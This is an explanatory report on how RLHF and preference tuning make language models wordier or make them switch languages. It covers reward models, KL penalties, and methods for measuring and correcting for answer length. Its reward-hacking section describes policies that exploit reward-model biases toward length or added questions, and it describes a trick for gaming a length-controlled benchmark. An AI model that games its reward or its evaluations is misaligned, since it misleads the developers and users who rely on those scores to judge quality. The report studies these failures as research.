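# Side effects of RLHF on language models: language switching and longer answers

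## How preference tuning works and what counts as a side effect

Preference tuning is a stage of training in which developers adjust a language model using judgements of which of two answers is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT. Preference tuning makes models more useful, but it also changes them in ways developers did not intend. For example, if a user asks what year the Berlin Wall fell, the model might write five paragraphs about the Cold War, the crowds at the crossing points and German reunification when "1989" would do. Or if a user asks in English how to store basil, the model might reply in English except for one word in Chinese characters.

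People often blame RLHF when a model switches languages or gives longer answers. Checking whether they are right requires knowing what each stage of training does, because every stage affects the finished model.

### The training sequence

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from The RLHF Book, an online textbook, Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through all the later stages of training, gave the name and the two terms of office and stopped. Later training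 can therefore also make output shorter, so "longer" has to be measured against a particular earlier version of the model.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the recipe most people mean by RLHF in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Next, for preference tuning, contractors ranked the model's own answers to 33,000 prompts. The researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings, then trained the language model to score well on it, using another 31,000 prompts. The resulting model was InstructGPT. SFT and reinforcement learning together change the look of nearly every answer, but at the largest model size they took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

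Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, usually go through another stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). According to the RLHF Book, the name dates from the work on Tülu 3 in autumn 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 made the method famous. The reward comes from a check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is correct, and not from human preferences. A check of correctness alone does not measure how long the reasoning is or what language it is in.

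### From comparisons to a reward

For each prompt, the InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, each with a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$. The reward model gives every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a single number $r_\theta(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry model, an old tool from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

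$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are each predicted to win half of the judgements. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other is predicted to win 73%, and one that scores 2 points higher, 88%. Fitting the reward model means choosing the parameters $\theta$ that make the observed choices most probable, which is equivalent to minimizing the average of $-\log P$ over all the pairs.

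This formula doesn't include the reason an answer won. Suppose that longer answers win 60% of the comparisons in a dataset, entirely because their writers took more care, and that length is the only difference the reward model can detect. The best fit then gives the longer answer a reward that is higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.4, even when that answer is careless. Real reward models detect much more than length, but the human choices they learn to predict are noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data with 69.6% accuracy.

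In the reinforcement learning step, the language model (the "policy", $\pi_\phi$) writes answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy, with a limit on how far a single update can push. The quantity to maximize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

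where the average runs over prompts and over answers that the policy itself writes. The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for making an answer more probable than it was under the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) used this same objective to train models to summarize Reddit posts. Its largest policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained with $\beta = 0.05$ and ended at a KL divergence of 14 from its starting point. Multiplying the two gives a penalty of about 0.7 per summary, roughly the reward needed to move a Bradley-Terry prediction from 50% to 67%. This penalty is large enough to matter, but a feature with a strong reward can easily outweigh it.

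Stiennon and colleagues use the KL term to keep the policy from collapsing onto a few stock outputs and to keep its outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The term penalizes only departures from the SFT model, so if that model already drops a Chinese word into one English answer in 500, the policy can keep doing so without penalty. Raising $\beta$ also holds back the changes that developers want. When Ouyang and colleagues found that their model had become worse at some standard tasks, including French-to-English translation, they tried raising $\beta$. The reward fell significantly, and scores on the two reading benchmarks they tracked never fully recovered. Mixing pretraining text into the updates worked better.

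Later methods drop some of these parts. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, doesn't use a separate reward model. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting models to a new target language, describes DPO as refining the policy through a loss built on the Bradley-Terry model. This loss replaces $r_\theta(x,y)$ in the first formula with $\beta \log(\pi_\phi(y|x)/\pi^{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, where $\pi^{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Training directly widens the gap in this term between the preferred and the rejected answer, and in its basic form DPO doesn't need to sample new answers from the model. GRPO keeps reinforcement learning but drops the extra network PPO uses to estimate expected reward. It samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one by its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard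 deviation. The reward can come from a reward model or from a correctness check, which is why GRPO is common in RLVR.

### Reward hacking

All of these methods increase whatever the reward measures, including features that merely accompany good answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets more reward through such features without doing the task better.

Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models gave this kind of credit. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so a good summary often ends with the poster's question. The researchers took human-written summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model scored the original summary higher in only 34.3% of cases, so the irrelevant question usually earned extra reward. The larger model scored the original higher in 74.5%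 of cases, so scale reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

The larger reward model had a milder form of the same weakness with length, undervaluing improvements that made a summary shorter. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. When an edit made the summary longer, the reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When an edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it 66.0% of the time and people 76.2%. (The paper's main text gives 62.6% and 76.4% for the shortening edits and doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the reward model's figure is well below the human one in both cases.)

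A policy will find such gaps during training, and it exploits them more the harder it is optimized. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against one reward model with different values of $\beta$ and had people judge the outputs. Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, predicted preference stayed high while real preference fell, until higher reward went with worse summaries. In *Lecture 9* of a course that accompanies the RLHF Book, Lambert describes a cleaner version of the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and optimized against the proxies. The proxy's score kept rising while the gold score peaked and then fell. With larger proxies, the fall came later and was more gradual.

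Lambert distinguishes over-optimization from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimized policy earns more reward even on new prompts. But the reward is an imperfect measure of the intended behavior, so rising reward on held-out prompts is no evidence against reward hacking.

Some unwanted length can come from the instructions given to labelers rather than from hacking in this sense. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it, then listed the size, weight and density of the ball, the material of the pumpkin and the distance between them. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. If so, the labelers followed their instructions and the reward model predicted their judgments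 correctly, so a more accurate reward model would not have helped.

The labeling instructions for *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), a system that answers questions by searching the web, could also encourage longer answers. They gave a rough order of priorities for the overall rating, with additional helpful information third, even if it did not answer the question directly, and irrelevant information last. Adding material could therefore improve an answer's rating, usually with little risk of lowering it. This incentive doesn't show that answers became longer, but it is a reason to check the labeling guide before blaming the algorithm when a tuned model becomes wordy. The RLHF Book lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of RLHF, citing experiments by Singhal and colleagues.

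### What counts as a side effect

From here on, a "side effect" means an unintended change in the model that shows up when one compares its responses to the same prompts before and after a training step.

The longer summaries in early RLHF work meet this test for a side effect. Stiennon and colleagues had restricted their training data to summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to limit the effect of length on their results, but their policies still learned to write longer ones. On news articles, which neither version had trained on, the average summary from the 6.7-billion-parameter model went from 127 characters after SFT to 175 after RLHF. On the Reddit posts, length accounted for about a third of that model's gain over SFT in human preference. Longer summaries of the news articles got higher ratings on average, and the researchers thought their model would have done better still with more words.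 A side effect is therefore not always a defect, and whether extra length is one depends heavily on the task.

By contrast, one of the earliest reports of a language problem fails the test. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. Over 96% of their data was English, which may be the cause. But they did not count the cases, and they compared InstructGPT with plain GPT-3, which rarely followed such instructions at all. The behavior could have come from SFT, the reward model, or both, and we would need the SFT model's answers to the same prompts to find out.

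Anyone can make that comparison for some open models, because their developers released the versions from before and after preference tuning. Lambert compares the SFT and DPO versions of three models, Tülu 3 70B and two sizes of OLMo 2, on the same 16 prompts. The SFT answers tend to be a single block of prose. The DPO answers give the same facts but open with a definition and break the rest into headings and numbered lists. Sixteen prompts are enough to show a change that affects nearly every answer, but far too few to detect rare events reliably. A language switch that occurs in 1% of answers has only about a 15% chance of appearing even once in 16 answers.

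### Causes that look alike from outside

A user cannot tell from the text alone which part of the system caused an odd output. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on long-winded examples produces long-winded answers without any preference tuning. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can change the language of the reasoning, and some of that change may carry over into the answer. The settings and software that turn a model's probabilities into text can also cause odd outputs.

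Sampling temperature, the most important setting, controls how often the model outputs less probable tokens. If the odds favor an English word over a Chinese one by 999 to 1 at temperature 1, they shrink to about 100 to 1 at temperature 1.5 and grow to about 19,000 to 1 at 0.7, even though the model is the same. Comparing two training stages at different temperatures can therefore make RLHF appear to have a side effect that it doesn't have, or hide a real one.

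Two early papers show that the measured difference between RLHF and supervised models can depend on choices other than the RLHF training. Nakano and colleagues found that carefully tuning the supervised model's training time and sampling temperature closed much of the gap they had originally seen between it and the reinforcement learning model. Stiennon and colleagues scored summaries by their word overlap with human-written ones, and the RLHF models scored slightly below the supervised models at temperature 0 but above them at higher temperatures.

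Serving software can also cause faults. If it formats the conversation differently from the way training did, or ignores the marker with which the model ends an answer, the text can continue well past its natural end. Compressing a model's weights to save memory slightly changes its probabilities, which may be enough to make it produce a rare token. The easiest first test is therefore to run the same model in different serving software, with the same prompts and a temperature of 0. If the problem persists, the next step is to go back one training stage at a time, keeping everything else fixed. A customer who can only use the finished model through someone else's interface can do almost none of this, and should be cautious about naming a cause.

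A reasoning model produces a chain of thought and a final answer, and training may put pressure on only one of them. In this report, "language mixing" means alternating between languages inside the chain of thought, and "language switching" means output in a language that neither the prompt nor the task calls for. A model can mix languages while it reasons and still answer entirely in English. Many products hide or summarize the reasoning, so their users would not see the mixing.

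Switching languages is sometimes appropriate. Bilingual people do it often, even within a sentence, which linguists call code-switching. They switch to quote someone, to include or exclude a listener, to signal a shared background, or because one language has the better word. It is an ordinary skill that depends on knowing the listener will follow. A user who writes in a mix of Hindi and English may well want the same mix back, and a translation or a Spanish lesson has to contain two languages. The Chinese word in the basil answer is a fault because the user gave no sign of reading Chinese and an English word would have worked as well. A program that only counts scripts can flag appropriate switches along with faulty ones.

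## Measuring answer length and comparing answers of unequal length

Researchers can tell whether preference tuning made a model wordier by measuring the length of its answers to the same prompts, with the same settings, before and after tuning. It is harder to tell whether the wordier model is worse, because people and model judges both tend to pick the longer of two answers. A model can therefore raise its win rate just by writing more.

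### A length audit

Answer lengths are easier to compare across checkpoints when every checkpoint gets the same few hundred prompts, chosen to resemble what the model's users ask. If the prompts change between runs, the lengths can change too, because a set with more essay requests gets longer answers out of any model. Grouping the prompts by the kind of answer they need also helps, because a single average would not show differences between the groups. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, found that Grok 4 Fast wrote a median of 1.5 characters more than necessary when asked for one line of code, and 153.5 more when asked a short factual question.

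A fair comparison also keeps the temperature, system prompt, token limit and serving software fixed. The system prompt is easy to forget. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) notes that Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3 asked for concise responses to very simple questions. Comparing Claude 3 under that prompt with another model that has no system prompt would partly measure the effect of Anthropic's instruction.

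Then run the model as it stood after each training stage, not just the first and last versions. In the experiments of *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, the pretrained Llama 3 8B averaged 1,935 words per answer on one set of prompts, and the finished Instruct version averaged 145. This looks like a cut of more than 90%, but much of it may come simply from learning to stop, and preference tuning could still have lengthened the answers relative to SFT. (On a different set of prompts the same pretrained model averaged only 185 words, which is another reason to keep the prompts fixed.)

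A reasoning model's chain of thought and final answer should be counted separately, because a model that reasons for 3,000 tokens and then answers in 50 is slow and expensive but not wordy to the reader. Borisov and colleagues counted only the visible answer, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same with reasoning as without it (89.8 and 86.8 excess characters, well within the margin of error). Tokens are a fine unit if the checkpoints share a tokenizer. Across model families, characters or words are safer, because different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens.

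Reports of answer length should include the median and the spread as well as the mean. Suppose 95 of 100 answers have 200 tokens, and the other five get stuck in a loop and run to 4,000. The mean is 390 and the median is 200. A model that wrote 390 tokens every time would have the same mean but a different problem. The first model needs a fix for its loops, perhaps in the serving software, while the second may have learned to write more.

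It helps to count how many answers hit the token limit, because cut-off answers lower the mean. If the limit is 1,000 tokens, and 2% of answers reach it before tuning and 30% after, every answer that would have run longer is counted as 1,000 tokens, and the audit understates the growth. The median stays correct as long as fewer than half of the answers reach the limit. A reasoning model may use up its allowance on reasoning before it finishes the answer, so the cut-off answer looks concise. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, switched off reasoning in seven of the language models they used as judges, partly so that it wouldn't leave too few tokens for the verdict.

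The measured change in answer length should have a confidence interval. A simple method is to divide each prompt's answer length after tuning by its length before, take the median of these ratios, and bootstrap that median. Bootstrapping means drawing prompts at random with replacement until the sample is as large as the original set, recomputing the median, and repeating this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting medians is the interval. Using a ratio for each prompt removes most of the variation between prompts, which is usually much larger than the effect of tuning. If each prompt has several answers, the bootstrap should resample prompts rather than answers, because answers to the same prompt are not independent.

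Reporting scores without their uncertainty intervals makes rankings look more certain than they are. In Borisov and colleagues' table of the ten least wordy models, GLM-4.7 ranks fourth with a score of 66.3, plus or minus 40.8. That range includes the scores of all the other models in the table except the top-ranked one.

### Excess length in current models

Borisov and colleagues built the benchmark YapBench to measure how much unnecessary text models write when a short answer is clearly enough. An audit shows only whether length changed. YapBench has 304 English prompts: 60 unclear or empty messages, 126 factual questions and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that would still be correct and clear, such as "George Orwell" for the author of *1984*. A model's score on a prompt is the number of characters it writes beyond the length of that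 answer, with a minimum of zero. The overall score is the average of the three category medians.

Of the 76 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest wordiness score, at 22.7. When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, it replied with one word. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 all named Jupiter, then added its diameter and a comparison with the other planets. Among the 57 models with known release dates, newer ones tended to be wordier, but the correlation was only 0.21, so release date accounts for about 4% of the variation.

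The benchmark is weak evidence about whether RLHF lengthens answers, because the models differ in every stage of training and none is tested both before and after RLHF. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the original ChatGPT line, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, so the method doesn't always produce long answers to short questions. The benchmark also leaves out tasks where detail helps, and its authors acknowledge that the choice of a minimal answer is partly subjective.

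### Do judges prefer longer answers?

In most human preference datasets, the longer answer is preferred more often than the shorter one. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* uses 3,200 pairs of answers that volunteers wrote and ranked for the OpenAssistant project. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and in the rest the two answers were within ten words of each other in length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that the preferred answer was longer in 58% of pairs in a dataset from Anthropic.

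Counts like these don't establish length bias, because the longer answers may have been better. But they show how a bad judge can look acceptable, since a program that always chose the longer answer would agree with the human labels in 58% of Zhao and colleagues' pairs. They therefore report accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the longer answer and pairs where they preferred the shorter one. The program would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses the difference between these two accuracies as its measure of length bias, so a judge that is about equally accurate on both groups scores close to zero.

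The same paper cites Zheng and colleagues (2023), whose work popularized language models as judges, for the finding that such judges often favor longer answers. According to Borisov and colleagues, Saito and colleagues (2023) reported that GPT-4 favored longer answers of comparable quality. Because "comparable quality" is hard to define, I find a result from Chiang and Lee (2024), which Borisov and colleagues also describe, more convincing than either finding alone.

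Chiang and Lee had GPT-4 compare answers to arithmetic questions. It systematically preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones, even though the prompt included the answers to the questions.

Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether newer judges still have this bias. Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons with expert human labels, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. It was below 0.011 for all of them. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long and supposedly no better. His score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. Both papers tested all five of these judges:

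| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Net preference for the longer answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

Soumik's experiment used only 50 pairs, which leaves a margin of error of up to about 0.28 either way, so only the top two scores are clearly different from zero. The paper's detailed results also contradict one of its summary claims, that all five judges preferred the concise answer. The design is still better suited to the question, because the two answers are meant to have equal content. On another 25 pairs, where Soumik had cut the shorter answer off partway, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that didn't prefer padded answers could recognize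 missing content.

The near-zero correlations are harder to interpret. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels on roughly 79% to 85% of the pairs that people had not called a tie. If people preferred longer answers even slightly on those pairs, verdicts that match theirs so often should also show some correlation with length. Either length and human preference were unrelated on MT-Bench, or the measure is not very sensitive. Norman and colleagues used a single set of judging instructions and warn against concluding that the bias is gone. Anyone who relies on a model judge should probably test it on padded and unpadded versions of the same answers, which takes an afternoon.

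### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark with 805 instructions. The model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer every instruction, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's creators originally did not correct for the judge's preference for longer answers because the data they examined showed a similar preference in people. Once developers started competing on the leaderboard, writing longer answers became an easy way to raise a model's win rate.

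Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, ask what the win rate would be if the two models' answers had the same length. They model the judge's preference on instruction $x$ as

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b} \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

where $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the baseline and $\sigma$ the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first difference, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the tested model's general advantage. In the length term, $\ell_m - \ell_b$ is the difference in answer length and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the tenth. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others for the baseline.

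The calculation goes as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty $\gamma_x$ of each instruction from all the models on the leaderboard together.
2. For each model separately, fit the remaining coefficients to the judge's 805 preferences.
3. Set the length term to zero, leaving the other terms as they are.
4. Compute the predicted probability for every instruction and average them. This is the length-controlled win rate.

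In a simplified example without the instruction term, a model's answers are as long as the baseline's on half of the prompts, where it wins 45% of the time, and 300 tokens longer on the other half, where it wins 60%. Its raw win rate is 52.5%. The 45% win rate at equal length gives $\theta_m - \theta_b = -0.20$, since $\sigma(-0.20) = 0.45$. The standard deviation of the length difference is 150 tokens, so the longer answers have a length feature of $\tanh(300/150) = 0.96$. A 60% win rate on those prompts requires the model and length terms to sum to 0.41, so $\phi = 0.63$. Setting the length term to zero gives a predicted win rate of 45% on every prompt, so the model loses to the baseline after the adjustment despite its raw win rate of 52.5%.

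To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked the same models to be as concise as possible or to answer with as much detail as possible. This is how the win rates moved, in percent:

| Model | Raw: detailed | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Controlled: detailed | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
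| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |

The adjustment works very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. It does less for Claude 2.1, which still gains five points when asked for detail, and it slightly widens GPT-3.5 Turbo's range. Dubois and colleagues report that the typical variation across the three prompts fell from 25% to 10%, but they measure it relative to each model's average win rate, and the adjustment also raised many of those averages. Some of the remaining variation may be legitimate, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful.

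The form of the regression suggests another reason, which is that the length coefficient is fitted separately for each model and so depends on how that model's results vary with the length of its answers relative to the baseline's. If a model pads every answer by about the same amount, there is little variation from which to estimate the coefficient. The regression also includes a mild penalty on large length coefficients, so most of the benefit of uniform padding is counted as part of the model's general advantage, which the adjustment doesn't remove.

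Dubois and colleagues added that penalty to prevent a different trick, which is to cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters and keep only the best ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to the answers' shortness. Without the penalty, this trick raised GPT-4's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. With the penalty, the trick still raised it to 12.2%.

Across 38 models, length control raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98. The gain is promising but could be due to chance (bootstrap p = 0.07). GPT-4's June 2023 version, whose answers averaged little more than half the baseline's length, rose 20 places. The largest drops were among open models that had been through RLHF. We would expect this if their developers had been exploiting the judge's length bias, deliberately or not, but it doesn't show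 which part of their training was responsible.

### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better, then fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which ran it at the time, added answer length and three counts of formatting elements to that model as style features. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gets a value of 0.33 when the answers are 40 and 20 tokens long, but 0.02 when they are 520 and 500.

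Length had a coefficient of 0.249, about eight times that of any formatting feature. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer in relative terms wins about 56% of votes against an otherwise equal opponent. This edge is modest in a single comparison, but models on a leaderboard are often close together, and controlling for length alone moved Grok-2 mini from 6th to 15th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 8th. Unlike AlpacaEval's method, style control estimates one length effect from all the votes, so it can also correct the score of a model that pads every answer equally.

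The method is still in use. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe it in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, on Arena's current website, and Arena's staff maintain a downloadable style-controlled text ranking. In *Text style control is out of sync*, a user complained that Gemini Flash 3.5 was missing from the data, and a maintainer updated the data by hand and promised to look into the automatic updates. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extends the controls to emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. A rank from any of these sites is hard to interpret unless the reader knows whether it was adjusted.

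### When longer answers are better

Useful information takes up space, so adjusting for length can penalize a model for giving more informative answers. In the worked example above, the model may have written 300 extra tokens on exactly those prompts where it had something to add. If so, the 60% was deserved and the adjustment was wrong to lower it. The instruction term helps only when the same prompts are also unusual for the baseline. LMSYS raises this problem about its own analysis, noting that explaining the reasoning behind an answer makes it both longer and better, and that a regression on past votes can't separate the two effects.

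*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, which depends on length. In its controlled experiments, length affected judges through information mass. A judge that picks the longer answer may therefore be responding to the additional content rather than to length itself.

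A more informative answer is not always better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested judges that compare answers about images, where the more informative answer is sometimes wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when these misleading cases made up 32% of the data, but accuracy fell to slightly above chance when the share rose to half. Extra words can also be hedges rather than useful explanation. Borisov and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that wordy answers were often less accurate and that models tended to produce them when uncertain.

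Instead of adjusting the score, evaluators can compare answers of about the same length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* proposes AdapAlpaca, which selects reference answers to match the length of the tested model's. Evaluators then don't have to predict how a judge would have rated an answer nobody wrote. But the method only measures quality relative to answers of similar length, so a model that answers "What year did the Berlin Wall fall?" with five excellent paragraphs could still do well.

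*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* argues that many prompts have no right length without more context. A request for information about a tennis player could call for two sentences on a phone or several pages in a report. The paper therefore adds a word limit to each prompt. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and a judge compares the rest on quality. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49% of prompts, compared with 7% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The test is strict because each limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. Someone choosing a model for a product can instead set the limit to suit the product, so that the judge doesn't have to decide how much detail is too much.

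## Length learned from preference data and reward models

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of how RLHF makes answers longer. The researchers ran the usual sequence of SFT, reward model and PPO on three datasets, worked out how much of the rise in reward came from length, and then changed parts of the sequence to see which mattered.

The main experiments all used Llama-7B, a small and now old model, and PPO adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. The preferences came from three datasets. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chat replies that a language model wrote under different instructions (for example, to be unhelpful in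 one of them), so nobody had to judge them.

| Dataset | Mean tokens after SFT | Mean tokens after PPO | Win rate of PPO over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 58% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 58% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 63% |

The win rates come from language models judging answers to 500 prompts per dataset, so the judges' own length bias may have inflated them. Singhal and colleagues also capped answers at 256 tokens. The Stack average after PPO is at that cap, so nearly every answer must have reached it, and we don't know how long those answers would have been without it.

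### Non-length reward gain

Reward rose along with length on all three datasets. To separate the two, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the SFT and PPO models within each bucket. The non-length reward gain is the average of these differences:

$$\text{NRG} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\left(\bar r_b^{\,\text{PPO}} - \bar r_b^{\,\text{SFT}}\right)$$

where $\bar r_b$ is a model's average reward in bucket $b$, $n_b$ is the number of answers in the bucket from both models together, and $N$ is the total number of answers.

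Suppose answers fall into two length buckets. Short answers score 0.0 on average before tuning and 0.1 after, and long answers score 1.0 before and 1.1 after. Long answers make up 20% of the output before tuning and 80% after. The average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. But within each bucket the average rises by only 0.1, so the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14% of the total. The other 0.6 comes from the model writing long answers more often.

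In the real experiments, the non-length share of the reward gain was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. The Stack figure is probably high because the SFT model's answers were already close to the length cap, which left PPO little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

The 2.0% figure for WebGPT is less reliable because the PPO answers were so much longer that few buckets contained answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The non-length shares were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. The WebGPT share was higher than before, but length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

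Like the length-controlled win rate, this measure can't separate extra words from the useful content they may add. A low non-length share is therefore a reason to read some of the longer answers before deciding whether the extra words are useful.

### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything in the answer except its length:

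$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

$L$ is a target length, which they set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 78 tokens gets a reward of 0.5, one of 156 gets 1, and one of 234 gets 0.5. For comparison, they also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives each method's win rate over the SFT model, with the mean length in tokens in brackets.

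| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without a KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus four points, so this test could not detect a difference between the learned reward and the length-only reward. On WebGPT, the learned reward's win rate was two points higher, which may be noise, and its answers were nearly twice as long.

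Training towards a longer target seems to have improved the answers in some way besides length. A preference for longer answers among the judges can't alone explain the table's results on WebGPT and RLCD, where the longest of eight SFT answers was longer than what the length-only model wrote but won only about half of its comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty is responsible for the improvement. Repetitive filler is improbable under the SFT model, so it incurs a large penalty, and the model may be able to reach the target length with a smaller penalty by writing something more descriptive. The lower win rates without the penalty on WebGPT and RLCD support this explanation, though nobody checked what the extra words contained.

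An RLHF model's win over the SFT model is weak evidence that its reward model has learned what people value, because training with a reward based only on length produced the same result. Most reports of RLHF gains don't include this length-only control, although it is easy to run.

### How a weak tilt in the data becomes a strong one in the reward

The preference data favor longer answers only slightly. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models depend on length far more. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, scored them, and correlated the scores with the lengths. The average correlations were 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

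These numbers are compatible because they measure different things. A reward model that can detect only length, trained on data where longer answers win 60% of comparisons, will prefer longer answers only mildly. Length will still explain all the variation in its scores. The correlation between length and score depends on how much else the reward model has learned. If it can't predict most human choices from the content, even a weak length signal accounts for much of the variation in its scores.

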